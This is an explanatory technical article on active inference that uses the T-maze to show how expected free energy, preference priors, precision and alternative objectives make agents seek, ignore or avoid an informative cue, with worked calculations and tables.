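# Cue-seeking and cue-averse policies in active inference: information, reward and safety

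## The agent, the maze and the cue

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives, learns and acts. The agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses it to infer what is happening and choose what to do. The theory comes from neuroscience, chiefly from Karl Friston and co-workers at University College London, and engineers now use it to build artificial agents. Unlike most accounts of decision-making, it has the agent rank its options by expected free energy (EFE). Options score better on this measure if they are expected to lead to preferred outcomes or provide information, so an agent may make a detour just to find something out. Agents of other designs ignore the information or avoid it. Researchers have studied these behaviours largely in one small maze.

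### The T-maze

The maze is shaped like a T. The agent, usually a simulated rat or mouse, starts at the junction. One of the two arms holds a reward such as cheese, and the other holds a shock or nothing. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the reward. The reward's side varies at random from trial to trial, so at the start both arms are equally likely to hold it. In a common version, the agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it enters. If it goes straight to an arm, it picks the rewarded arm half the time, but it can instead use its first move to visit the cue and its second to enter the correct arm.

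Friston and colleagues (2015) introduced the task to active inference in *Active inference and epistemic value*. They proposed that agents choose by minimising expected free energy, and simulated the resulting behaviour. They argued that such an agent gathers information until none is left to gain, then collects reward. The agent in the maze follows that order, but other agents that minimise expected free energy may not, because the score adds the credits for information and reward together, and a large enough credit for one can outweigh the other.

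The maze's layout helps explain why it became the standard test. The cue location gives no reward, so an agent that goes there first must be getting something else from the visit. The problem is also small enough for a program to list every course of action and score each one. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) already treated the maze as an established model for showing information-seeking, and *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare planning objectives. The widely used Python library pymdp also includes it as a worked example, the *T-Maze Demo*.

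Versions of the T-maze differ in ways that affect behaviour, so a result from one may not hold in another. Some let the agent jump to any location in one move. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) allows only steps between neighbouring locations, so the agent must plan further ahead for the cue to be useful. In the pymdp version, the user can set the cue's validity, the probability that it points to the correct arm.

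### What the agent carries in its head

A hidden state is a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) specifies a maze in which the state combines the agent's location, which has four possible values, with the side that holds the reward, which has two, giving eight combinations. The agent's observations immediately reveal its location, so only the reward's side is uncertain.

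The agent's beliefs are probabilities over these states, and the word implies no conviction or awareness. At the start, the agent gives each side a probability of one half. When an observation arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At the cue location, a reading of "right" has probability one if the reward is on the right and zero if it is on the left, so the agent becomes certain that the reward is on the right. At the junction, the same reading has probability one half in both cases, so the agent's belief does not change.

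In larger problems this calculation requires too much computation, so agents approximate it by minimising variational free energy. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* that variational free energy measures how well the internal model fits observations the agent has already made, while expected free energy is used to rank its possible next actions. The agent therefore uses variational free energy for perception and expected free energy to decide whether to visit the cue.

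The probabilities that link states to observations are part of the generative model, the agent's probabilistic account of how hidden states change and produce what it observes. In the specification by van Oostrum and colleagues, the model includes the even starting odds, the reliability of each observation, and the rules that the reward stays put during a trial and that the agent cannot leave an arm after entering it. The correct arm yields a reward with probability 0.98, and the wrong arm yields a loss with the same probability. Experimenters often copy the true maze into the agent's model, so the agent knows every rule and is uncertain only about which arm holds the reward. Outside the laboratory, an agent's model is not guaranteed to be this accurate.

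A separate distribution, the preference prior, represents what the agent wants by giving those outcomes high probability, so it serves as a reward function. Van Oostrum and colleagues give a reward the weight 3, no reward the weight 2 and a loss the weight 1. Parr and Friston summarize the idea by describing reward as the log probability of an observation. The preference prior is distinct from the generative model, which may predict a shock with near certainty even when the preference prior gives shocks almost no probability.

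In active inference, a policy is usually a sequence of future actions, such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm". With four possible moves and two steps, there are sixteen such sequences. The agent scores them all, picks one, carries out its first action, observes the result and scores again. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, a policy is instead a rule for what to do in each situation. Nuijten and colleagues use "policy" for the rule and call the fixed sequence a plan. The distinction matters because a fixed sequence can't include a step that depends on what the agent observes, such as "then enter whichever arm the cue shows".

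### The score

Slightly simplified in notation from van Oostrum and colleagues, the expected free energy of a policy π is

G(π) = − E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

Here o stands for the observations still to come, s for the hidden states, C for the preference prior and q for the agent's beliefs. E is the average over the observations the agent predicts if it follows π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The agent favours policies with low G, so any term that is subtracted counts in a policy's favour.

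The quantity after the first minus sign is the pragmatic value. It is the average log probability that the preference prior assigns to what the agent might observe under this policy. A policy that probably ends in cheese has a high pragmatic value. Other authors call this term utility or extrinsic value.

The second quantity is the epistemic value, or information gain, which measures how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs, averaged over the possible observations. A fully reliable cue that settles an even choice between two arms has an epistemic value of ln 2, about 0.693 nats, or one bit. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, obtain this value for the cue in a simplified maze with cheese and a shock. Once the agent has read the cue, it has nothing more to learn about the side, so every further move has zero epistemic value and the agent's preferences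 alone determine where it goes.

The agent calculates this value from its own generative model before it has seen anything, so the cue has no such value unless the model represents it as informative. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) illustrates this in a T-maze with continuous positions, using two agents that differ in a single assumption. In the first agent's model, the cue gets sharper as the agent approaches it, while in the second's the noise is constant everywhere. The first agent reads the cue, learns that its initial guess was wrong and crosses to the other arm. The second settles in the arm that its initial beliefs favoured, because under its model moving closer to the cue would give it no extra information.

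G also appears in the literature as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the distance between predicted and preferred observations, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal.

### Seeking, ignoring and avoiding the cue

An agent is cue-seeking if it goes to an informative cue for the sake of the information. It is cue-indifferent if it gives that information no weight, and cue-averse if it avoids the cue even when a visit would not reduce its reward.

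Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, ran three agents through the same maze for 50 trials. The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese. The agent with only the epistemic term also went to the cue, but then had no reason to enter an arm, so it stayed there or returned to the junction. The agent with only the pragmatic term was indifferent to the cue rather than averse to it. It split its first moves evenly between waiting at the junction and visiting the cue, and when it visited, it used the information it found.

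An agent that seeks only reward, with no explicit credit for information, will still go to the cue if it can foresee that the reading will improve its next choice. *MATE* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning, uses a T-maze in which an "oracle" sits one step from the start, in the direction opposite to the goals, and the optimal policy for collecting reward visits it first. Wilson and colleagues separate the two motives by letting their agent plan only one step ahead. Their agent cannot foresee the use of the cue, so the bit of information itself has to attract it.

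Indifference and aversion are easy to confuse because both can produce an agent that never visits the cue. In the T-maze of Nuijten and colleagues, agents using two planning objectives without epistemic terms never visited the cue in 200 episodes and found the reward about half the time. Nuijten and colleagues attribute this to a missing incentive, since neither objective accounts in advance for the value of the reading. In a second maze, they gave the cue action a slightly lower prior probability. This gives an agent that ignores information a small reason to avoid the cue, even though its score includes no penalty on information.

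An agent can also visit the cue location without valuing the cue. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested a Q-MDP planner, which assumes that its uncertainty will resolve without any effort to gather information and so assigns no value to a cue. It still visited the cue location in 79 per cent of trials, and it guessed the wrong arm in 18 per cent.

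A cleaner comparison would offer two side branches that match in length, reward and later options, one with a cue and one blank. A cue-seeking agent takes the branch with the cue. A cue-indifferent agent has no preference, so a crumb of cheese in either branch would decide its choice. A cue-averse agent takes the blank branch, and would give up some cheese to do so. A designer who wants the agent to check the cue before acting can therefore persuade an indifferent agent with a small reward, but an averse agent needs a reward large enough to outweigh its aversion.

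Kouw's version of the score multiplies the information gain by a weight. At a weight of one, the agent minimises ordinary expected free energy, and at zero it has no drive for information. Kouw's derivation rules out negative weights, which would make information count against a policy. Aversion to cues can arise in other ways, and some rival planning objectives do penalise information gain. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes an agent that decides how many cues to take in before committing. Each cue brings information but also a penalty from uncertainty about how precise the cues are. Beyond a critical number of cues, the penalty exceeds the gain, so another cue raises expected free energy and the agent scores better by stopping.

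Kouw uses the term "cue-seeking", but most authors write of information-seeking, epistemic or exploratory behaviour, and "cue-averse" is not an established term. Both labels describe behaviour rather than a fixed trait of the agent. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* reports a simulated agent that visits the cue at first and stops after enough repeated trials. Its score has not changed, but it has little uncertainty about its situation left for the cue to resolve.

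### Two kinds of goal uncertainty

In all these mazes the agent has a fixed prior preference for the reward but does not know where the reward is. Which side of the maze holds the reward is an ordinary hidden state, and the agent can confirm its success when the cheese appears.

A different agent might know that there is cheese on the left and water on the right, but not which of them its owner wants fetched. The formula above can't represent this uncertainty, because van Oostrum and colleagues, like most authors, assume that the agent is given its preference distribution. To represent it, a designer has to add a hidden state for what the owner wants and make the preferences depend on that state. A useful cue is then anything that gives evidence of what the owner wants, such as an answer to a question. The agent can't learn whether the owner wanted cheese just by finding it.

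Uncertainty about where the reward is can look like uncertainty about the goal when it is written as a formula. Nuijten and colleagues make their preference distribution depend on an unknown quantity, but that quantity is the side of the maze that holds the reward, and the goal is always the arm with the reward. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (van de Laar, Koudahl and de Vries, 2024) comes closer to an agent that is unsure of its goals. It extends the T-maze so that the agent learns the statistics of its goals, though this is still some distance from working out what a person wants.

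An agent that does not know where its goal is may do harm while finding out, or may act on a guess when it could have checked. If it does not know what people want, it may competently pursue the wrong thing, and it will keep doing so if it ignores or avoids the evidence that would correct it.

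## Calculating whether the agent will visit the cue

Anyone who knows an agent's model and preferences can work out whether it will check the cue or guess. In a small maze, the calculation takes only a few lines.

The agent in this example stands at the junction and looks one move ahead. It can stay, go to the cue, or enter the left or right arm, and it considers both arms equally likely to be correct. The correct arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the wrong arm with probability 0.1. The cue always shows which arm is correct. The agent's log preferences are +1 for a reward, −1 for finding no reward in an arm, and 0 for anything it observes elsewhere.

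In *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), users enter preferences in this form, as relative log probabilities that need not be normalised. Only the differences between them affect behaviour, because adding a constant to all of them shifts every move's score by the same amount. The difference of 2 between reward and no reward means the preference prior makes a reward about 7.4 times as probable as no reward.

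### Scoring the four moves

The pragmatic value is 0 for every move. An agent that enters either arm expects a reward half the time, so the +1 and the −1 average to 0. At the junction and at the cue, it observes only neutral outcomes, which also score 0. With these preferences, the ranking of moves depends only on how much information each is expected to provide.

Visiting the cue gives the agent the full 0.693 nats of information about which side is correct, and staying at the junction gives it none. Entering an arm gives it some, because the payoff is evidence about the side. If the agent enters the left arm and finds a reward, the probability that left is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.9 by Bayes' rule. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1. Either result leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so the arm's information gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

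| Move | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Total (−G) | Share of choices, precision 1 | Share of choices, precision 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Cue | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 34.0% | 86.8% |
| Left arm | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Right arm | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 24.5% | 6.4% |

The cue beats each arm by 0.325 nats, which is exactly the uncertainty that a visit to an arm would leave behind.

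The size of this lead depends on whether the agent treats payoffs as evidence about the context. In the maze of Wilson and colleagues, both arms map to the same hidden state in the agent's model, and that state produces cheese or a shock with equal probability. Payoffs therefore provide no information about the context, so the arms have zero information gain and the cue leads by its full 0.693 nats, more than twice the lead in the example.

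The pymdp demonstration instead makes payoffs fully reliable by default, so a single visit to an arm reveals as much as the cue does. Its log preferences are +2 for cheese and −3 for a shock, which makes an even gamble worth −0.5. In a one-step calculation with these settings, the cue would lead by 0.5, only because the preference against the shock is stronger than the preference for the cheese. The demonstration's own agent, however, plans two moves.

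### From scores to choices

The agent turns its scores into choice probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

The sum runs over all available policies, which in this example are the four single moves. The precision γ sets how sharply the agent favours the best-scoring policy over the others.

At a precision of 1, staying has a weight of exp(0) = 1, the cue has exp(0.693) = 2, and each arm has exp(0.368), about 1.445. The weights sum to 5.89, so the agent goes to the cue with probability 2/5.89, or 34 per cent. The cue is the most likely single move, but the agent goes straight to one of the two arms 49 per cent of the time. At a precision of 8, the weights become 1, 256, 19 and 19, and the probability of visiting the cue rises to 87 per cent.

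Precision never changes the ranking of the options. Da Costa and colleagues explain that it works like an inverse temperature, so at high values the rule almost always takes the best option. They also note that some researchers interpret the firing of dopamine neurons as a signal of the same kind of confidence.

Published agents use very different precisions. Heins and colleagues set the precision to 16 by default, which would raise the cue's share in the example to about 99 per cent. Their agent also takes the most probable action by default instead of sampling. Van Oostrum and colleagues have no separate precision, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and their agent samples. Adding up their published policy probabilities by first move gives about 30 per cent for the cue, 27 per cent for each arm and 15 per cent for the junction.

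The one-step calculation reproduces those figures. In their maze the payoff is right 98 per cent of the time, so an arm yields 0.595 nats and the cue leads by less than 0.1 nats. Kouw uses the same payoff probability but has the agent take its most probable first action. The agent that minimised expected free energy visited the cue in all 200 trials. Under that rule, van Oostrum and colleagues' agent would also visit the cue every time. A visit rate of 30 per cent can therefore come from an agent that ranks the cue first, although someone who knows only the rate can easily mistake it for indifference.

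### A less reliable cue, a more confident agent

Suppose the cue is right only 80 per cent of the time. After reading it, the agent holds an 80/20 belief with 0.500 nats of uncertainty, so the information gain drops to 0.193 nats. Each arm still scores 0.368, which is now higher than the cue's score. At a precision of 8, the agent visits the cue 11 per cent of the time and picks each arm 44 per cent of the time.

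A cue's information falls much faster than its reliability. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time provides 53 per cent as much information as a perfect one, and a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time provides only 28 per cent. The break-even reliability for the cue in this maze is 90 per cent because the payoffs are also 90 per cent reliable. For a one-step agent, an arm is another cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and may also contain cheese.

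Crediting the arm for its information is questionable in a maze where the agent can't leave an arm once it enters, since it learns the side too late to use it. An agent that plans further ahead can take this into account, but one that relies on the one-step score can't, so it will skip a cue that would have improved its chances.

The agent scores the cue using its own model, so if a perfect cue is only 80 per cent accurate in the model, the agent makes the same choice as it would if the cue really were 80 per cent accurate. It may then never collect the readings that would correct the error.

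The agent's starting belief matters as much as the cue. Suppose the cue is perfect and the agent starts out 80 per cent sure that the reward is on the left. The cue can then remove only 0.500 nats of uncertainty. The left arm gives a reward with probability 0.74, so its pragmatic value is 0.48, and seeing the outcome provides 0.248 nats of information. Its total value is 0.728, which is higher than the cue's. The two options tie when the agent is about 69 per cent sure, so even a fairly weak belief is enough to make it skip the cue.

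Experimenters who want repeated visits therefore keep resetting the agent's uncertainty. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, a simulated agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one whose chance of reward depends on a hidden context. When the context changes at random from trial to trial, nothing the agent learned earlier helps it, so it samples the cue at the start of every trial. It then takes the risky option if the cue indicates a high chance of reward and the safe option if not.

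A stronger desire for the reward can also turn the agent away from the cue. If the log preference for a reward rises from +1 to +2 and nothing else changes, an even gamble is worth +0.5, and each arm scores 0.868 against the cue's 0.693. The agent switches from the cue to an arm when the preference reaches about +1.65. A stronger dislike of losing has the opposite effect. With the log preferences from the pymdp demonstration and the example's own payoff probabilities, the wrong arm now usually gives a shock, and each arm scores −0.132, which is worse than staying put. The cue's lead over the arms grows to 0.825.

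### What it takes to put the agent off

Adding a penalty for visiting the cue to the original example lowers the cue's total by the same amount. The agent switches to an arm once the penalty exceeds 0.325, about a sixth of the difference between reward and no reward on the same scale. Once the penalty exceeds 0.693, the cue's total drops below zero, and the agent would rather stay at the junction and learn nothing than read the cue.

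When the penalty for visiting the cue is between 0.325 and 0.693, the agent prefers gambling to reading the cue, but still prefers reading the cue to standing idle. Above 0.693, it avoids the cue even when the alternative offers no reward or information. Removing the arms from the choice, for example by blocking them until the agent has moved once, would therefore bring the agent back to the cue in the lower range but not above 0.693.

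A lower prior probability for the cue action can also penalize visiting the cue. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prior in its second maze, the Reactivity Maze. The prior is lower by a factor of 1.1, which is a penalty of ln 1.1, or 0.095 nats. Visiting the cue also moves the agent to a random location, and the agent can collect a guaranteed reward of 0.33 without the cue, compared with a maximum of 1.0 with it. In the one-step example, the agent would still favor visiting the cue under a penalty of 0.095 nats.

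A designer can penalize visiting the cue through the action prior or through the preferences, and the choice matters when the precision changes. Precision multiplies expected free energy, but the log prior of an action is added separately. To cancel the cue action's lead, an arm's prior must be about 1.4 times the cue action's at a precision of 1, and about 13.5 times at a precision of 8. A penalty in the preferences scales with precision along with the rest of the expected free energy, so its break-even point stays at 0.325.

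The preference prior can place an unintended penalty on visiting the cue. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the preference distribution as the part of the agent that determines its goal. In most of these agents, the distribution covers everything the agent can observe, including readings at the cue. The pymdp demonstration gives the agent no preference among cue readings or locations, and Kouw makes the goal prior uniform over everything except reward. The cue attracts the agent in these mazes partly because the preferences are neutral in this way.

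If the prior makes each cue reading less than about 72 per cent as probable as the neutral observation at the junction, the log preference drops by more than 0.325 and the agent prefers an arm to the cue. Below 50 per cent, it also prefers staying at the junction to visiting the cue. The agent still assigns the cue 0.693 nats of information and minimises its expected free energy correctly, so it avoids the cue because its preferences outweigh the information, not because the objective is faulty.

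Two ordinary modelling decisions can have this effect. A designer who wants the agent to pursue the reward above all might give reward a probability of 0.98, and 0.01 each to an empty arm and to seeing no outcome yet. A visit to the cue then counts as badly as a failed gamble, because seeing no outcome yet has the same probability as finding an empty arm. Each arm scores −1.94 and the cue −3.91, so at a precision of 1 the agent visits the cue only 6 per cent of the time. It is still twice as likely to go to the cue as to stay where it is, which shows that it avoids the cue because going there delays reaching an arm.

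The second decision, which is harder to spot, is how to divide probability among the observations. If each location gets the same total probability, which a designer might consider neutral, the cue scores no better than standing still. The junction offers one possible observation but the cue location offers two, "left" and "right", so each reading gets half the probability of the observation at the junction. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.693, which exactly cancels the information gain. Giving each observation the same probability avoids the problem.

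### Risk and ambiguity

Some programs compute expected free energy in its other form, risk plus ambiguity. Van Oostrum and colleagues derive one form from the other using Bayes' rule. The amount an observation is expected to reveal about the hidden state equals the amount the hidden state would reveal about the observation. Information gain is therefore the uncertainty of the predicted observation minus the ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state. Combining the uncertainty of the predicted observation with the pragmatic value gives the risk.

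Risk is a true divergence between predicted and preferred observations only if the preferences form a proper probability distribution. Apart from the agent's location, which it always knows, the example has five possible observations: reward, no reward, the view from the junction and the two cue readings. The exponentials of their log preferences sum to 6.086. Dividing each exponential by this sum turns it into a probability and adds ln 6.086, or 1.806, to every move's expected free energy.

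| Move | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.806 | 0 | 1.806 |
| Cue | 1.113 | 0 | 1.113 |
| Either arm | 1.113 | 0.325 | 1.438 |

Lower values are better here, so the ranking is the same as before: the cue, then the arms, then staying. The cue again leads the arms by 0.325, and the softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities because the added constant cancels. The pymdp library calculates information gain and pragmatic value, while in Heins's *Tutorial 1* the reader builds an agent from risk and ambiguity. With the same preferences over observations, the two programs should rank the moves identically.

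Active inference agents are described as averse to ambiguity because of the second form. Ambiguity here means only the uncertainty about an observation that would remain if the agent knew the true state, so an agent can avoid ambiguity and still go where it doesn't know what it will find. Before the agent reads the cue, it can't predict the reading at all. But if it knew the correct side, it could predict the reading perfectly, so the cue's ambiguity is zero. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark. The person at the switch doesn't know what the room will look like, but expects to find out by looking.

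A broken cue that lights up left or right at random is as unpredictable as a working one. Knowing the correct side would not help the agent predict it, so all 0.693 nats of its unpredictability are ambiguity and its information gain is zero. In the example, visiting such a cue would have the same expected free energy as staying at the junction. An agent that minimises expected free energy is drawn to uncertainty it can resolve, but unpredictability alone does not make an option more attractive to it.

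In the table, the agent prefers the cue to an arm because the cue has zero ambiguity. Staying also has zero ambiguity, but the agent prefers the cue because it has lower risk. The agent's preferences are spread evenly over the neutral observations. Visiting the cue can lead to two of them, so it matches that spread better than staying, which always leads to the same one.

This division depends on how the designer describes the maze. In pymdp, the agent always observes "no cue" when it is away from the cue location, so the observation is perfectly predictable. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, the agent instead observes left or right at random when it is away from the cue, so staying at the junction carries 0.693 nats of ambiguity. Visiting the cue has the same total advantage over staying in both versions, but in the second, all of that advantage comes from the ambiguity term.

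Ambiguity can influence a choice only if it differs between the options. In the continuous maze of *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, ambiguity differs between options only for the agent that expects the cue to get sharper at close range. That agent's epistemic value peaks exactly at the cue, even when the experimenters move the cue to a part of the maze the agent has no other reason to visit.

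The ranking does change when risk is defined over hidden states, as Da Costa and colleagues also do, by comparing the states the agent expects with the states it prefers. Suppose a designer gives equal preference to every state in which the agent is at the junction or at the cue. In both places the agent expects the reward to be on either side with equal probability, so the risk is the same. If the junction also has zero ambiguity, as in pymdp's description of the maze, the cue loses its 0.693-nat advantage over staying and the two tie. This is the halving problem again, because equal preferences over states imply that each cue reading is half as probable as the one observation available at the junction. With the random readings of van Oostrum and colleagues, the junction is ambiguous, so the cue leads again. A designer who switches from preferred observations to preferred states should therefore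 recalculate the scores, even if every preference still looks neutral.

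## Choosing an objective that seeks, ignores or shuns information

The agent in the previous section goes to the cue because it minimises expected free energy, which subtracts a policy's information gain. A designer could also leave the information gain out, or add it. Researchers have often argued that the subtraction follows from the theory, because an agent that minimises free energy must also plan to minimise it in the future, and so will seek information. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) identifies a gap in that argument. When the paper extends ordinary free energy to future observations, the resulting agent tries to learn as little as possible.

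### Carrying free energy into the future

Ordinary variational free energy applies to an observation o that the agent already has:

F = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p(o, s)]

Here q(s | o) is the agent's belief about the hidden state after the observation, and p(o, s) is the probability its generative model gives to that observation and state together. The average runs over states. Writing p(o, s) as p(o | s) p(s) splits F into two parts:

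F = − E[ln p(o | s)] + KL(q(s | o) ‖ p(s))

The expectation in the first part is the accuracy, which is high when the agent's beliefs make the observation probable. The second part is the complexity, which measures how far the beliefs have moved from where they started. An agent that minimises F explains what it saw while changing its beliefs no more than it has to. Limiting the change is useful in perception because it keeps the agent from reading too much into a single observation.

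To score a policy π, Millidge and colleagues keep the same terms, make them depend on π, and average over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF):

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The tilde marks a model that the designer has biased towards preferred outcomes. If the bias sits in the likelihood, so that p̃(o, s) = p̃(o | s) q(s | π), the FEF splits just as F did:

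FEF(π) = − E[ln p̃(o | s)] + E[KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s | π))]

The complexity term now measures how far the agent expects a future observation to move its beliefs, which is the information gain, or how much it expects to learn. This term is added to the total the agent minimises, so the objective penalises learning.

Expected free energy differs from the FEF in one place:

EFE(π) = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

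The FEF starts with the belief the agent will hold after the observation, and the EFE with the belief it holds before. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the biased model and leaves E[ln q(s | o) − ln q(s | π)], which is the information gain. Hence

EFE(π) = FEF(π) − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that epistemic value is in the EFE by construction, and that variational inference does not supply it.

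They support this by comparing what the two quantities bound. Variational free energy is useful because it never falls below surprise, the negative log probability of an observation, so lowering it limits surprise. The FEF keeps that property for future observations, with surprise measured against the agent's preferences. When the agent's inference is accurate, the EFE equals expected surprise minus the information gain. It therefore lies below expected surprise, and an agent can lower it by increasing the information gain.

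The EFE can still be a good objective. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, the information gain is zero and the gap closes, and what the agent has learned may have helped it get more reward. Millidge and colleagues accept this argument, but note that it is the usual practical case for adding a curiosity bonus in reinforcement learning. It is a reason for a designer to include the information-gain term, but not a proof that free energy minimisation requires it.

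### Where the preferences sit

The two objectives always differ by the information gain, but whether an agent that minimises the FEF avoids information depends on how the designer builds the preferences into p̃. In their main comparison, Millidge and colleagues factorise the model differently for the FEF and the EFE, which exaggerates the contrast. Applying each factorisation to both objectives shows what determines whether an agent seeks or avoids information.

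Suppose the biased model is the preference prior C(o) multiplied by the true posterior q(s | o). The posterior then cancels in the FEF, leaving only − E[ln C(o)], the negative of the pragmatic value. An agent that minimizes this FEF is therefore indifferent to information. An appendix to the paper gives the same result for exact inference. The EFE for this model subtracts the information gain from − E[ln C(o)], which gives the formula from the first section.

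If the designer puts C(o) in place of the likelihood, the biased model becomes C(o) q(s | π). The FEF is then the negative pragmatic value plus the information gain, so the agent is cue-averse. The EFE for this model has no information term, so a programmer who copies the definition of the EFE but pairs it with this model will build an agent that ignores the cue.

With no preferences, the biased model is the agent's own predictive model. The FEF then equals the entropy of the predicted observations, which is the sum of the ambiguity and the information gain. At the junction the agent always sees the same thing, so the FEF of staying there is zero. The cue has two equally likely readings, so the FEF of visiting it is 0.693 nats.

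The example from the previous section shows how far these objectives diverge. Its preferences give every move a pragmatic value of zero, so only the other terms affect the scores. The table omits the constant that normalises the preferences and adds a broken cue that lights up left or right at random. Lower scores are better.

| Objective | Stay | Working cue | Broken cue | Either arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
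| EFE, preferences times posterior | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.368 |
| FEF, preferences times posterior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FEF, preferences in place of likelihood | 0 | +0.693 | 0 | +0.368 |
| FEF, no preferences | 0 | +0.693 | +0.693 | +0.693 |

When preferences replace the likelihood, the FEF reverses the EFE's ranking. At a precision of 1, the agent stays at the junction 35 per cent of the time and visits the cue 17 per cent of the time. At a precision of 8, it stays 90 per cent of the time and almost never visits the cue. It also prefers the broken cue to the working one, because the broken cue's light is random and carries no information. The agent with no preferences avoids both cues equally, because it avoids unpredictable readings whether or not they are informative. Both agents would choose a blank branch over a working cue, so only a test with a broken cue would distinguish them.

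The result for the agent with no preferences also depends on how the designer describes the maze. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, where readings away from the cue are random, staying at the junction also carries a penalty of 0.693 nats, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid the cue.

A designer can also delete terms from the EFE. If the agent's preferences are flat, only the information gain remains, and the agent follows optimal Bayesian design, a statistical method for choosing the experiment expected to be most informative. If the information gain is removed, the agent maximises expected utility, as in ordinary decision theory. The 50-trial comparison in the first section tested both deletions, but it did not include an agent with the sign of the information term reversed, so it shows indifference to information but does not test aversion to it.

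The averse objective has nevertheless been seriously proposed. Millidge and colleagues note that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković introduced an equivalent quantity in 2018, called predicted free energy.

### The dark room

Critics of the free energy principle have long raised the dark-room problem, which is that an agent that acts to minimise surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing surprising will happen. Animals do not behave like this, but the FEF agent with no preferences does. It stays at the junction because every other place in the maze carries a penalty of 0.693 nats.

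Defenders of the free energy principle usually answer the dark-room objection by saying that all animals have preferences. An animal's model makes it highly probable that the animal is warm and fed, so slowly starving in a dark room would be surprising. They add that minimizing expected free energy favors actions that provide information, and an animal would soon have nothing left to learn in a dark room.

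Changing the preferences alone can make a cue-averse agent leave its starting position. In the version with preferences in place of the likelihood, an arm becomes as good as staying put when the log preference for a reward rises from +1 to about +1.74, and better above that. But the agent then guesses at an arm without visiting the cue, because the cue still carries a penalty of 0.693 nats and offers no reward. For the agent to choose the cue in a one-step calculation, the designer would have to make each cue reading more than twice as probable in the preference prior as the view from the junction. For the EFE agent, each reading only had to be more than half as probable as that view.

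An averse agent may still seek information if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose it plans two moves and allows the second to depend on the cue's reading. With the original preferences, the correct arm has a pragmatic value of 0.8, which exceeds the 0.693-nat penalty for the reading, so the agent goes to the cue. If the designer shrinks both log preferences from 1 to 0.8, the arm's value falls to 0.64 and the agent stays at the junction, giving up reward to avoid learning where the reward is. An indifferent agent with the same foresight would visit the cue in both cases, because the reading improves its chances of reward and carries no penalty.

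### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues looked for an objective that credits information and also has a clear starting point. They begin from the idea that an agent should act so that what it predicts comes to match what it wants. The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) measures the mismatch:

FEEF(π) = KL(q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s))

With the biased model written as preferences times posterior, this becomes

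FEEF(π) = E[KL(q(o | s) ‖ C(o))] − information gain

The information gain has the same sign in the FEEF as in the EFE. Unlike the EFE, the FEEF becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so a single objective can serve for both perception and planning. The FEEF also separates two models that are easy to confuse. The agent predicts with an unbiased model and compares the predictions with a temporary copy that the designer has biased towards the preferences. An agent with only the biased model would overestimate the probability of the outcomes it prefers.

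The second difference, which matters more in the maze, is that the FEEF equals the EFE minus the ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues describe the subtracted term as a further push to explore, because it draws the agent towards states where it is unsure what it will observe. They suggest that the FEEF could be a "plug-in replacement" for the EFE in many agents.

In the example, replacing the EFE with the FEEF would remove the agent's preference for reading the cue over gambling. The FEEF drops the EFE's ambiguity term, which leaves only the risk over observations. Using the risk figures from the previous section, staying scores 1.806, while the cue and both arms score 1.113. The FEEF does reward information, but here it rewards noise equally. The broken cue and a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time also score 1.113, because in each case the agent expects to see left or right with equal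 probability.

### The case for expected free energy

In the standard defence of the EFE, Friston and colleagues (2015) argued that any alternative would be inconsistent. An agent's prior beliefs about its policies drive what it does. According to the free energy principle, those beliefs, like everything else about the agent, change to minimise free energy. The agent must therefore expect to choose policies that minimise free energy in the future, since otherwise it would not be a free-energy-minimising agent.

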